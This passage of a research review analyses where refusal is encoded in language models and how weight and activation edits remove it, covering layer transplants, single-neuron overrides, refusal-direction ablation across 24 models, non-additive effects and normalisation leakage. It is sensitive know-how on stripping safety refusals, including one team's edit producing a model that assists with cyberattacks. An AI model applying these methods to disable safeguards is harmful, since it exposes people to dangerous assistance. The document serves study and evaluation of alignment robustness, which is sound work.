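*HiddenDetect* (2025) applied the scaling check to LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B, a model that accepts images as well as text. It used a separate method to identify layers 16 to 29 as the most safety-aware, and strengthening all of these layers together produced the most refusals. The language part of that model has the same 32-layer design as Llama 2 7B, yet this band starts after the original Llama 2 band ends. The evidence supports the idea that aligned models begin to separate harmful from harmless requests in a particular region, but it doesn't establish that a sharply bounded set of layers carries refusal. The original paper also proposed freezing its band during fine-tuning to protect refusal, which separately tests whether the band matters.

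### Moving weights into a model that doesn't refuse

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) ran the most direct test of whether particular weights are sufficient to produce refusal. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, they copied weights from a safety-aligned model into a matching model without that alignment, then counted how many harmful requests the hybrid refused.

The experiments used two pairs of models. In the Qwen pair, which has 28 layers, the recipient was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and the donor was RealSafe-R1-7B, which had received safety training on about 15,000 examples. In the Llama pair, which has 32 layers, the recipient was Llama 3.1 8B and the donor was a version fine-tuned on safety data. The paper describes that donor as built on the instruct version. If the recipient was the base model, the transplanted weights carried general instruction training as well as safety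 alignment.

For each of three benchmarks, the researchers kept up to 30 harmful requests that the donor refused and the recipient answered. They read every reply themselves. The table gives the number of refusals out of 30, in the order TwinPrompt, SGXSTest, AdvBench:

| Weights copied from the donor | Qwen pair | Llama pair |
|---|---|---|
| Attention parts of all layers | 5, 2, 10 | 5, 0, 0 |
| MLP parts of all layers | 19, 17, 27 | 21, 4, 17 |
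| First half of the layers, both parts | 8, 11, 10 | 18, 2, 10 |
| Second half of the layers, both parts | 9, 11, 18 | 0, 2, 0 |
| MLP parts of layers 8 to 11 only | 7, 3, 10 | 2, 0, 1 |

In every comparison, the MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as the attention weights. This fits Wei and colleagues' observation that the weights most important for safety and those most important for general ability overlap less in MLP parts than in attention parts. But the MLP parts also hold roughly seven times as many weights as the attention parts in the Qwen design and four times as many in the Llama design. The experiment therefore shows that MLP weights as a group carry most of the refusal that can be transferred this way, but it doesn't show that a typical MLP weight matters more than a typical attention weight.

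In the Qwen pair, copying all the MLP weights also made the hybrid refuse 11 of 30 harmless TwinPrompt requests, while copying the attention weights caused no such refusals. In the Llama pair, neither transplant made the model refuse any of the five harmless requests available for that test.

Zong and colleagues then divided the MLP parts into blocks of four layers and searched for the best combination. Starting from the recipient, they repeatedly added whichever block produced the most refusals. If blocks tied, they chose the one with more answers that were safe but not explicit refusals. They ran this search six times, once for each pair on each benchmark, and the block of layers 8 to 11 was chosen first every time.

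Layers 8 to 11 ranked first in all six comparisons, but the margins were small. For the Qwen pair on SGXSTest, five of the seven blocks tied at three refusals. For the Llama pair on the same benchmark, no block produced any refusals, so the tie-break alone decided the order. On the other two benchmarks, layers 8 to 11 won in the Llama pair with only two refusals and one refusal out of 30. These layers alone therefore had almost no effect there, even though all the MLP weights together restored 21 refusals on TwinPrompt.

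The totals also suggest that the pairs store refusal differently. On TwinPrompt, the single-block counts for the Llama pair add up to 3, compared with 21 from moving every block, so the blocks seem to produce refusals mainly in combination. The counts for the Qwen pair add up to 25, more than the 19 from moving every block, so several blocks can evidently produce some of the same refusals independently.

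In five of the six searches, adding more aligned weights reduced refusal at some point. In the Qwen pair on TwinPrompt, refusals fell from 24 with six blocks to 19 with all seven. In the Llama pair on SGXSTest, they fell from 8 to 4 with the addition of the seventh of eight blocks. One possible reason is that each donor block is adapted to the donor's attention weights, which these hybrids lack. Chance may also have contributed, because the models generated answers with some randomness and each test had at most 30 prompts.

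The team repeated the experiment on the Qwen pair with 100 harmful prompts. MLP weights again led to far more refusals than attention weights, 61 against 8. Layers 8 to 11 again produced the most refusals of any single block, but they had 13 against 11 for layers 20 to 23, a difference that chance could easily produce. The drop after the last block, from 64 refusals to 61, was also small. The team did not run an equivalent check on the Llama pair. The larger prompt set used the same filter, so the results don't show how the hybrids would behave on ordinary harmful requests.

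Transplanting half of the network at a time gives mixed evidence for a refusal centre at layers 8 to 11. On the 100 prompts, the second half of the Qwen model's layers restored 44 refusals, while the first half, which contains that block, restored only 24. In the Llama pair, nearly all the effect came from the first half. Layers 8 to 11 may be a good place to begin a transplant in both architectures even if they don't account for most of the refusal in either. The researchers didn't remove this block from the donors, so it is still unknown whether the donors need it to refuse.

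### Can a few neurons control refusal?

Two 2026 papers examine individual neurons, the units inside an MLP. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) found that intervening on one neuron ended most refusals in seven Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. On average, the models then complied with about 92% of harmful requests, nearly as many as after directional ablation at every layer. Because the intervention did more than switch the neuron off, it shows that one neuron can override refusal but not that refusal normally depends on that neuron. In four Qwen models, the neuron already responded to harmful prompts before alignment. This needn't conflict with the lack of an angle gap in other pretrained models, because one neuron's signal can be too small to change the angle between whole activations.

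Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, found 50 neurons in the last fifth of Qwen3 4B's layers that control the wording of refusals. Disabling the neurons reduced the model's preference for refusal words over compliant ones by 64%, and copying their activations from a harmful prompt made the model refuse all six harmless prompts tested. But when the researchers disabled them on 520 harmful requests, the model gave harmful help only three times, each time with disclaimers. It mostly replaced its standard refusal with a warning that the request was illegal or unethical. In a separate check on the small set of prompts used to find the neurons, 12 of 14 refusals were scored as turning into compliance, so the result depends on the scoring method. Unit 42, the security research group at Palo Alto Networks, where the researchers work, said the result showed that refusal sits in a thin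 layer that an attacker could disable. The 520 replies support the narrower conclusion that the neurons mostly affect how the model refuses. In Gemma 2 9B, disabling the neurons found by the same method had no effect on refusal.

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found little evidence that any single attention head controls refusal in a Llama model. Replacing the activations of one head at a time turned at most 3 of 49 mistaken refusals into compliance, and none of the 15 heads tested changed any of 10 refusals of harmful requests. The few changes came from heads in late layers. Shifting the whole residual stream at layer 30 had a larger effect, lowering the rate of mistaken refusals from 55% to about 18%. However, shifting the stream at a layer can reduce refusal even if that layer does not produce it, so this result does not show that layer 30 produces refusal.

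### Why the locations differ

The table gives each location as a percentage of the model's depth, which is the layer number divided by the total number of layers.

| Study | Kind of test | Model | Location of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Necessity, removing weights | Llama 2 7B and 13B | Weights taken from every layer |
| Zhao and colleagues | Necessity, removing layers | Llama 2 7B | 13–19% |
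| | | Mistral 7B | 6–19% |
| *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* | Scaling weights | Llama 2 7B | 19–44% |
| | | Llama 3 8B | 19–38% |
| | | Gemma 2B | 33–61% |
| | | Phi-3 mini | 34–47% |
| *HiddenDetect* | Scaling weights | LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B | 50–91% |
| Zong and colleagues | Sufficiency, moving weights | Qwen pair | 29–39% for the best single block |
| | | Llama pair | 25–34% for the best single block |
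| Kazemi and colleagues | Intervening on one neuron | Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 | Roughly 33–67% |
| Liu and colleagues | Necessity and sufficiency, 50 neurons | Qwen3 4B | 81–97%, mainly for wording |
| *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* | Replacing activations of single heads | A Llama model | Late layers, with weak effects |

Differences between models explain only part of this spread. In Llama 2 7B alone, layer removal pointed to layers 4 to 6, the original scaling search to layers 6 to 14, and the repeated search to bands ending anywhere from layer 16 to layer 29.

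A better explanation is that refusing takes several steps, and the experiments interrupt or measure different ones. The model has to interpret the request, detect that it is harmful and produce the words of a refusal. Deleting early layers probably disrupts the first step, which the others depend on. In the Llama models, angles between activations show that harmful requests become distinct around the second quarter of the layers. Liu and colleagues measured the model's preference among possible opening words, and a search based on that measure will tend to find neurons near the output, where the model selects its words.

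The design of a search also limits what it can find. Zhao and colleagues removed consecutive layers, the scaling search assumed a single continuous band, and Zong and colleagues moved fixed blocks of four layers. Each procedure returns a band or a block even if the relevant layers are scattered. The repeated scaling search found several peaks, which suggests that the layers may be scattered.

None of these locations determines how many layers an edit must change. Even if layers 8 to 11 were the best single block to transplant, removing the refusal direction from those layers alone might have little effect on refusal if later layers add it back to the residual stream.

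## How many layers must be edited, and how much does this vary?

Hadetskyi and colleagues tested how many layers must be edited by editing a growing share of the layers in each of 24 open-weight models and counting the refusals that remained. The models ranged from Qwen3-0.6B, with 0.6 billion parameters, to Kimi K2, with a trillion. Editing 30% of the layers lowered the refusal rate by 39 percentage points in one model and had no effect in another.

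The team at Cracken AI wanted a model for authorised hacking tests that would help with cyberattacks but still refuse other harmful requests. They had largely achieved this in Kimi K2, and ran the larger experiment to find out which features of a model make such selective refusal possible.

### Six edits to each model

For each model, the researchers computed refusal directions from prompts about cybersecurity and removed them from the weights of some layers. They edited 5% of the layers, then 10%, and so on up to 30%, choosing layers by the same rule in every model. In a model with 32 layers, 5% is one or two layers and 30% is about ten. After each edit, they tested the model on 360 harmful requests from three public benchmarks.

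In some models, refusal fell steadily as the share of edited layers grew. In others it rose and fell erratically, and in the rest, including Mistral-Large, it hardly changed at any step.

The erratic curves are surprising, because each additional edited layer should remove more of the refusal signal. Small movements may be chance, since *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* found that repeated runs of GLM-5.3-Flash on the same prompts differed by one to three points. Larger movements could occur if a bigger set of layers leaves out an important layer that a smaller set included. A partial edit also changes the input to every later layer, and those layers may not respond smoothly.

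The table shows how much models can differ, even when they come from the same developer.

| Model | Parameters | Type | Fall in refusal after editing 30% of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | Dense | About 48 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | Dense | About 13 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.2 billion | Dense | 38.9 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.8 billion | Dense | 1.4 points |
| Mistral-Large | 123 billion | Dense | 0 points |
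| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | Mixture-of-experts | 22.8 points |

Percentage-point drops in refusal rate are hard to compare between models that start at different rates, because a model that refuses half of all requests can drop by at most 50 points. Hadetskyi and colleagues note that some models, such as Qwen3-0.6B, were not very safe before the edit.

They rated 12 models as highly susceptible, seven as partly susceptible and five as resistant, but their descriptions don't always match these ratings. In their list of models, they rate GLM-4.7 and Llama 4 Maverick as partly susceptible, but in the main text they describe GLM-4.7 as fully resistant and Maverick as having collapsed in every category of harm. They also describe Gemma 3 27B as having collapsed, although it lost only about 13 points. The ratings are therefore best read as rough groupings.

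### The share and the choice of layers

The experiment does not directly give the number of layers that must be edited. Suppose a model has $L$ layers, and let $R(S)$ be its refusal rate after an edit to a set of layers $S$. The share needed to bring refusal down to some target rate $\tau$ is

$$f(\tau) = \min_S \left\{ \frac{|S|}{L} \; : \; R(S) \le \tau \right\}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of layers in the set. Finding this minimum would mean testing every possible set, and there are more than 64 million ways to choose ten layers from 32. Hadetskyi and colleagues tested six sets per model in the main experiment. If an edit to 30% of the layers reaches the target, the needed share is at most 30%. If it fails, a different 30%, or even a smaller set, might still succeed.

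The choice of layers had a very large effect. The researchers compared two rules for choosing layers in nine models. One rule always did at least as well as the other, and with 30% of the layers edited, the difference reached about 70 points, which is larger than any difference between models in the table above. The 70 points probably come from a different set of prompts, since Qwen3-8B, one of the models with a large gap between the rules, lost only 38.9 points in the main results. Neither rule had any effect in Mistral-Large.

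Two studies could therefore report very different shares of layers edited for the same model only because they chose layers differently. This weakens Hadetskyi and colleagues' conclusion that refusal is spread more widely in many modern models. They write that Arditi and colleagues found editing two or three middle layers as effective as editing all of them, and that this no longer holds for many modern models. But Arditi and colleagues' experiments ablated the direction at every layer, so they provide no baseline for such a trend. A failed edit to a few layers in a newer model could also mean that those were the wrong layers.

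How the refusal direction is estimated also matters. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (Petrov, 2026) found that, in a model with two billion parameters, a direction computed from harmful and harmless prompts on the same topics had almost no effect. With a more conventional estimate, editing a single layer ended all ten test refusals. Ten prompts are too few to show that one layer is generally enough. But Hadetskyi and colleagues also matched the topics of their prompts, so that the direction would capture harmful intent rather than the subject of cybersecurity. Some of their models may have kept refusing because the direction was poorly estimated, not because refusal was spread over many layers.

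### Some kinds of refusal fall sooner

The effect of an edit also depended on the type of request. The table gives the average fall in refusal across all 24 models after the researchers edited 30% of the layers, along with the results for Kimi K2.

| Category | Mean fall | Median fall | Kimi K2 before | Kimi K2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 22.3 points | 17.0 points | 98% | 74% |
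| Cybercrime | 15.5 points | 11.5 points | 88% | 51% |
| Harassment | 14.0 points | 10.0 points | 88% | 74% |
| Chemical and biological | 13.3 points | 8.0 points | 100% | 88% |
| Illegal activities | 12.3 points | 6.5 points | 91% | 85% |
| Copyright | 8.2 points | 5.0 points | 50% | 40% |

Although the edits targeted cybersecurity, refusals of requests for misinformation fell the most on average. The mean drops are all larger than the medians because refusals fell much more in a few models than in the rest. The change in refusals of copyright requests varied most between models, and in some models these refusals rose. Most categories had only about 50 requests, so a single reply changes a model's score by about two points.

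Kimi K2 was the only model in which refusal of cybercrime requests fell much further than refusal in every other category. The gap was even wider on the team's own test set, where cybersecurity refusals fell from 100% to 7%. The edited model still refused every request for explicit content, 88% of requests for misinformation, 75% about violence, 56% about illegal goods and 44% that would violate someone's privacy.

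The same edit to the same model left a refusal rate of 7% for cyberattacks on one test set and 51% on the other. Hadetskyi and colleagues found that the edit worked best on requests similar to those they had used to compute the direction. Editing 30% of the layers might therefore seem nearly enough when measured on the first test set but far too little when measured on the second.

The researchers also compared the refusal directions for different categories in five models, which did not include Kimi K2. The cybersecurity direction had a cosine similarity of between 0.56 and 0.70 with the others, while the directions for violence and illegal goods had a similarity of 0.94 with each other. If two directions of length 1 have similarity $c$, removing one leaves a fraction $1-c^2$ of the other's squared length, which is 64% at a similarity of 0.6 and 12% at 0.94. An edit aimed at violence would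 therefore almost certainly affect refusals about illegal goods too, but an edit aimed at cyberattacks could leave much of the model's other refusal behavior in place.

This geometry can't explain why refusal fell more for misinformation than for cybercrime, the target of the edit. Hadetskyi and colleagues suggest that some refusals take a smaller modification to remove. For instance, the refusal signal might be weaker for a request for a misleading article than for a bomb recipe, so a small reduction would be enough to make the model comply.

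### Did the edits damage the models?

The researchers tested each model on a sample of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects. The largest fall was 2.8 percentage points, in DeepSeek-V3, and no other model's score changed by more than 0.6 points. The loss of refusal therefore doesn't seem to result from a general decline in ability.

However, a stable MMLU score is fairly weak evidence that an edit did no harm. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) tested four editing tools on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. After one edit, Yi 1.5 9B lost only 1.6 points on MMLU, but its score on a test of school maths fell from 70.9% to 52.1%. Multi-step arithmetic may require more of a model's processing to stay intact than answering multiple-choice questions does. Hadetskyi and colleagues did not test multi-step arithmetic, so their edits could have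 done damage that MMLU did not detect.

### What predicts a model's response?

Hadetskyi and colleagues conclude that training method and architecture best predict how a model responds to editing, and that size does not determine it. They found that models trained with DPO lost the most refusal, typically about 30 points. Models trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt) lost 5 to 8 points.

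The table below groups the researchers' ratings by training method. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a reinforcement learning algorithm often used in RLHF.

| Training method, as labelled in the study | Developer | Highly susceptible | Partly susceptible | Resistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Alibaba | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| PPO and DPO | Meta | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| BOND, WARM and WARP | Google | 2 | 1 | 0 |
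| DPO and GOAT | Microsoft | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO | Allen Institute for AI | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | DeepSeek, Moonshot | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| RLHF | Z.ai | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Undisclosed | Mistral | 0 | 0 | 2 |

With only 24 models divided among eight methods, most groups are too small to reveal much about a method. In seven of the eight groups, all the models also come from a single developer. If both Mistral models resist the edit, the data can't show whether the cause is their safety training, their pretraining data, their architecture, or something else Mistral does differently.

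The researchers write that GRPO "consistently" gives low susceptibility, but Qwen3-8B, which they label as GRPO-trained, lost 38.9 points. That label is also doubtful. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), only the largest Qwen3 models went through the full training process, which included a reasoning stage that used GRPO. The developers trained the 0.6-, 8-, 14- and 30-billion-parameter models mainly to imitate larger Qwen3 models. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B both learned this way, so training method can't easily explain why the first lost 38.9 points and the second 1.4.

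DeepSeek-V3 is also hard to reconcile with the claim. Its developers used GRPO, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), but Hadetskyi and colleagues put it in a different training group and rated it highly susceptible. Their training label for Meta's models is also questionable, because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) states that Meta explored PPO but chose DPO.

In Young's comparison of editing tools, Zephyr 7B was the only model that had been through DPO alone, and it refused just 2 of 100 harmful requests after the edit. This seems to support the claim about DPO, but Zephyr's developers had not trained it specifically for safety, so it may have refused few such requests even before the edit.

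A better way to test the effect of training is to compare models of the same size and architecture. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) compared six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had varied the safety measures in its training data. A version trained on filtered text, with unsafe passages rewritten to be educational or cautionary, refused the most harmful requests before the edit but lost many of those refusals afterwards. The version that lost the least also had training examples of refusals and tags marking harmful text. This is good evidence that training can affect how much refusal survives an edit, but it doesn't show whether DPO or GRPO matters. The researchers also edited activations instead of weights and used only 50 harmful prompts per model.

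The evidence that architecture predicts susceptibility is weak. Hadetskyi and colleagues rate 8 of the 15 dense models and 4 of the 9 mixture-of-experts models as highly susceptible, and 3 dense models and 2 mixture-of-experts models as resistant. They report a higher median loss for dense models but acknowledge that the two groups overlap substantially. They suggest that mixture-of-experts models resist more because they spread a richer variety of concepts across their experts, but they did not test this.

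Size may matter more than they conclude. Nine of the 12 smallest models are highly susceptible, compared with three of the 12 largest. Among Meta's models, the three smallest are highly susceptible and the three largest are not. They are right that a larger model isn't always harder to edit, as Kimi K2 and Mistral-Large show. Seven of the nine mixture-of-experts models are also among the 12 largest, so any effect of size is hard to separate from that of architecture.

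### What "resistant" means

A different edit may still remove refusals from a model that Hadetskyi and colleagues rate as resistant. They acknowledge that other tools can remove refusal from models such as Mistral-Large, though across all categories and not only for cybersecurity. They also caution that a model may resist their edit because it doesn't represent cyberattacks separately enough from other harms for an edit to target them, and not necessarily because its safety training is good.

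Other studies ranked the models differently. In a comparison by Agnihotri and colleagues, a Qwen3 model lost no refusals, while Llama 3.3 lost more than any other widely used model. Hadetskyi and colleagues rated Llama 3.3 70B as only partly susceptible and found that Qwen3-8B's refusal rate fell by 38.9 points. After an automated search for a good edit, Young found that Qwen3-8B still refused 25 of 100 harmful requests. The studies used different edits, prompts and, in some cases, model sizes, so their results don't necessarily contradict one another. They do suggest that a model's family alone doesn't determine how it responds to an edit. In a later comparison of older and newer releases, Young also found no uniform trend with model age.

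Scoring by keywords adds uncertainty. In Young's first study, a search for stock phrases classified 72% of 900 replies as non-refusals, while a trained classifier put the figure at 96%. With GLM-5.3-Flash, phrase matching made the opposite error and missed some refusals. In Young's later study, keyword counts and a judge model agreed on average but differed by about seven points on individual models. Errors of this size couldn't easily explain the difference between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, but they could move a model from one susceptibility rating to another.

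Hadetskyi and colleagues also did not systematically test edits to more than 30% of the layers. They expect most models to continue the trends seen up to that point. That assumption is risky for a model whose refusal rate has hardly changed by then, because parts of an edit that have little effect separately can have a large effect together.

### Small effects that add up to a large one

In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, Shi, Chen and Shen divided the weights that write to the residual stream of GLM-5.3-Flash into three groups. The first contains the attention parts of all 45 layers. The second, which they call dense, contains the ordinary MLPs of the first three layers and the shared experts. The third contains the other experts. Each of the remaining 42 layers has 288 of these, of which each token uses eight.

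The researchers removed the same refusal direction from the outputs of every combination of these groups. They tested the model on 256 harmful requests that they had not used to find the direction. The unedited model refused 94.9% of them.

| Groups edited | Refusal rate | Fall in refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.910 | 0.039 |
| Dense | 0.934 | 0.016 |
| Experts | 0.801 | 0.148 |
| Attention and dense | 0.883 | 0.066 |
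| Dense and experts | 0.654 | 0.295 |
| Attention and experts | 0.408 | 0.541 |
| All three | 0.173 | 0.776 |

If the effects added up, editing all three groups would lower refusal by 0.039 + 0.016 + 0.148 = 0.203, but refusal actually fell by 0.776. The remaining 0.573, or 74% of the total effect, appeared only when the researchers edited the groups together. This share was 76% when they scored replies with a rule about opening phrases instead of the judge model, so the result doesn't depend on the judge model.

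The toy example from earlier shows how this can happen. The embedding, layer 1 and layer 2 contributed 0.6, 3.0 and 3.4 to the component along the refusal direction, for a total of 7.0. Suppose the model refuses whenever the total is above 2. Editing layer 1 alone leaves 4.0, and editing layer 2 alone leaves 3.6, so the model still refuses. Editing both leaves 0.6, and the model complies. Both edits are needed to end refusal, even though the contributions to the residual stream simply add.

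Self-repair could produce the same pattern. If the experts and the attention parts each compensate when the other's signal is lost, an edit must reach both. The experiment does not distinguish self-repair from a simple threshold. Shi and colleagues also caution that their results describe the effects of editing the groups and do not show that refusal is located in any of them.

### Is there a needed fraction?

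When the effects of edits don't add up, no part of a model accounts for a fixed amount of refusal. In GLM-5.3-Flash, editing the dense group lowers refusal by 0.016 if it is edited first and by 0.235, about 15 times as much, if it is edited after the other two groups. For the attention group, the figures are 0.039 and 0.481. Shi and colleagues averaged each group's contribution over all possible orders of editing, which gave 54% for the experts, 32% for attention and 14% for the dense group. They treat these percentages as a convention for dividing up the joint effect, not as a measurement of where refusal lies.

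The size of an edit can therefore be a poor guide to its effect. The experts account for more than 99% of the edited matrices (about 79% counting only the experts that process a given token), but editing them alone achieved less than a fifth of the full reduction in refusal. Editing the remaining matrices as well lowered refusal by another 0.628.

Counting layers would be even more misleading here. Editing the attention parts and editing all three groups both change all 45 layers, an edited share of 100%, but the first lowers refusal by only 0.039 and the second by 0.776. The effect also depends on where researchers remove the direction. Removing it from the activations after each layer left 26.5% of requests refused, compared with 17.4% when it was removed from everything that writes to the stream, although both interventions covered every layer.

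Shi and colleagues varied the kinds of weights they edited, not the number of layers, and studied only one model, so their experiment doesn't prove that effects are also non-additive across layers. But a threshold or self-repair would work the same way across layers. If so, refusal might hardly change as the share of layers edited rises to 30%, then fall sharply at 40% or 50%. The flat curves that Hadetskyi and colleagues found can't rule this out.

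With a threshold, the share of layers that must be edited would also depend on how high the threshold is. In the toy example, an edit must reach both layers if the model refuses at any total above 2. If it refuses only above 5, editing either layer is enough. The needed share halves, even though the refusal signal is spread over the layers in the same way. A model might therefore require a large edit because many of its layers contribute to refusal, or because even a weak signal is enough to make it refuse.

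Even editing every layer does not stop a model from refusing some requests. After Shi and colleagues edited all three groups in every layer of GLM-5.3-Flash and saved the result, the model still refused 62% of the requests involving violence in one benchmark, 50% of those involving sexual content and 48% of those involving hate and harassment. It refused only 15% of requests about illegal goods and services, and none of the 31 requests about cybercrime in another benchmark. These rates are imprecise because most categories had between 20 and 30 requests, but the difference between violence and illegal goods is unlikely to be due to chance.

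This leftover refusal also affects comparisons between benchmarks. The smallest drop in refusal rate, 41 percentage points, was on a benchmark where the original model refused only 51% of requests, so the rate had less room to fall. The highest refusal rate after the edit, 48%, was on a benchmark with many requests about violence, sexual content and self-harm.

The edits described earlier, which removed up to 12 category-specific directions, lowered refusal of violent, sexual and hateful requests from 98.6% to between 20% and 47%, but removing more directions did not steadily lower it. These figures overstate the drop, because up to a fifth of the replies were cut off before reaching an answer, and the judge did not count those as refusals. Either something other than these directions carries the remaining refusals, or the model can restore the signal after the edit. Editing more layers would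 not help in either case, because these edits already covered every layer.

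## Why do some models keep refusing after the same kind of edit?

If a model keeps refusing after an edit that removes refusal from similar models, its refusal may be spread over more layers or directions, which would make its alignment deeper in at least one sense. But several other causes could produce the same result, some of them unrelated to depth.

| Possible cause | What would support it |
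|---|---|
| Refusal uses more layers or directions | An edit that reaches more of them works where a narrower one fails |
| Different safety training | Copies of one model, trained in different ways, respond differently to the same edit |
| Normalisation lets part of the direction through | Correcting the edit for normalisation lowers refusal |
| Self-repair | Later layers write more of the refusal signal after the edit than before it |
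| A poorly estimated direction | A better estimate works on the same layers |
| Too little search | More attempts turn up an edit that works |

The causes can overlap. For example, safety training might make a model resistant by spreading refusal over more directions or by strengthening self-repair. Hadetskyi and colleagues concluded from their 24 models that training method predicts how models respond. Even if it does, that doesn't explain how training has this effect.

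### Five pairs of older and newer models

Young tested a claim by the developer of ARA, the optimisation-based edit, that direction-based edits increasingly fail on newer models. The test used five pairs of models, each made up of an earlier and a later release from the same family. The models in four pairs had between 22 and 32 billion parameters, and those in the fifth had 7 and 4 billion.

For each model and type of edit, a program tried 100 settings. For each setting, it counted how many replies to 100 harmful prompts contained stock refusal phrases. It also measured how much the edit changed the model's probabilities for the first token of its answers to harmless prompts, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are unchanged. Young kept the setting with the fewest refusals among those under a fixed KL limit. The resulting model then answered 972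 harmful prompts that the search had not used, and WildGuard, a language model trained to detect refusals and harmful content, classified the replies.

The table shows how much more the newer model of each pair refused than the older one, in percentage points. The direction-based column averages three methods, or four for the small Qwen pair.

| Pair | Before any edit | After direction-based edits | After ARA |
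|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen3.8 27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B and Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409 and 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3.5 4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

The OLMo pair fits the developer's report best. The two unedited models refused almost equally often, but one direction-based method left a refusal rate of 3.6% in the older model and 65.0% in the newer one. With ARA, the rates were 13.3% in the older model and 10.8% in the newer one. The Mistral pair shows no such pattern, and in the larger Qwen pair ARA was the method that did much worse on the newer model.

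In three pairs, the newer model already refused more before editing. Subtracting that difference removes almost all of the direction-based increase in both Qwen pairs and turns the Mistral result into a decrease of 19 points. Some of the newer models' extra refusals may also come from training on the test prompts or similar ones, rather than from better safety training in general, because most of the prompts come from benchmarks that were public before these models came out.

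Direction-based edits left an average of 4.7 points more refusal in Gemma 4 than in Gemma 2, but the difference depends on the prompts. On 200 requests for malicious code, from a collection Young had helped compile, the edits left 49.3 points more refusal in Gemma 4, while on the 772 public prompts they left 6.8 points less. The OLMo increase appeared on both sets, but it was 45.2 points on the public prompts and only 4.8 on the code prompts, where most edited models refused very little.

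### How much of this is chance?

The search begins with random settings, so a second search can end with a different edit. Young repeated all ten searches on the small Qwen pair. The refusal rate changed every time, by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. With ARA, the newer model's refusal rate was 14.2 points higher than the older model's after the first search, but the two rates were the same after the second.

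If $d_i$ is the change between the first and second run of search $i$, the standard deviation of a single run is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2} \approx 9.2 \text{ points}$$

with $n = 10$. The 2 is there because each difference contains the random variation of two runs. For the same reason, the gap between two separately edited models has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, or about 13 points. A gap would have to exceed roughly 26 points, two standard deviations, to stand out from this noise. Of the 16 comparisons between an older and a newer model in the four larger pairs, one for each pair and method, only five did.

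A constant $\sigma$ may be unrealistic, because a refusal rate of 3% has little room to vary. Young therefore also tried a version in which the standard deviation depends on the refusal rate $p$:

$$\sigma(p) \approx 0.83 \, p(1-p)$$

This gives 21 points at a refusal rate of 50% but only 4 points at 5%. Only one of the 16 comparisons then stands out, the OLMo one with 3.6% and 65.0%. When the methods are averaged, the direction-based increase in the OLMo pair is the only change in the four larger pairs that exceeds the noise under both assumptions. Even that isn't certain, because the estimate of $\sigma$ is rough and comes from ten repeated searches on much smaller models than the OLMo pair.

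Replies can also change without a new search. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* reports that 18 of 256 harmless prompts went from refused to answered when the same Gemma model was run a second time, with matched hardware and software and no deliberate randomness.

### What a fixed budget measures

In this study, a model is harder to edit if more refusal remains after 100 attempts within the KL limit. This doesn't measure the share of layers edited, because the search could vary both how many layers it edited and how strongly. Two models with the same remaining refusal could therefore have had very different numbers of layers edited. A model that still refuses may need edits to more layers or stronger edits to the same layers, or the search may have missed a better edit by chance.

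Young gave the same test to eight edited models that other people had published, and four refused less than the best edit the search had found for the same original model. The published version of Olmo 3.1 refused 0.7% of the time, compared with 10.8% for the search's best edit, and for Qwen3.8 the rates were 1.4% and 14.0%. The four published models changed the originals' answers to harmless prompts more than the search's edits did, but their average scores on five tests of ability were within a point of the originals'. So the model that most clearly resisted direction-based edits lost almost all its refusals to an edit that the search either missed or had to reject because it exceeded the limit on such changes. The search's figures are best read as upper bounds on how much refusal an edit must leave.

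ARA may also have done poorly on Qwen3.8 because its search failed to find a better edit. The edit it found left a refusal rate of 40.4%, whereas a published ARA edit of the same model, made with the same default settings, left 26.4%.

### Normalisation lets part of the direction through

Some models rescale what each layer produces before adding it to the residual stream. Both Gemma models and both OLMo models in the four larger pairs do this. If $o$ is the output of an attention or MLP part, coordinate $j$ of the vector that reaches the stream is

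$$y_j = \frac{\gamma_j \, o_j}{\text{rms}(o)}$$

where $\text{rms}(o)$ is the root mean square of the output's coordinates and $\gamma_j$ is a learned multiplier for that coordinate. A weight edit makes $r \cdot o$ zero, but what matters is the component after rescaling:

$$r \cdot y = \frac{1}{\text{rms}(o)} \sum_j \gamma_j \, r_j \, o_j$$

This is guaranteed to be zero only if all the multipliers are equal.

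In the toy example, $r$ = (0.6, 0.8), and layer 2 wrote (3, 2) before the edit and (0.96, −0.72) after it. If the multipliers are 2 and 1, the output that reaches the stream has a component along $r$ of 2.04 without the edit and 0.68 with it. A third of the component remains, even though the edit removed all of it from the weights.

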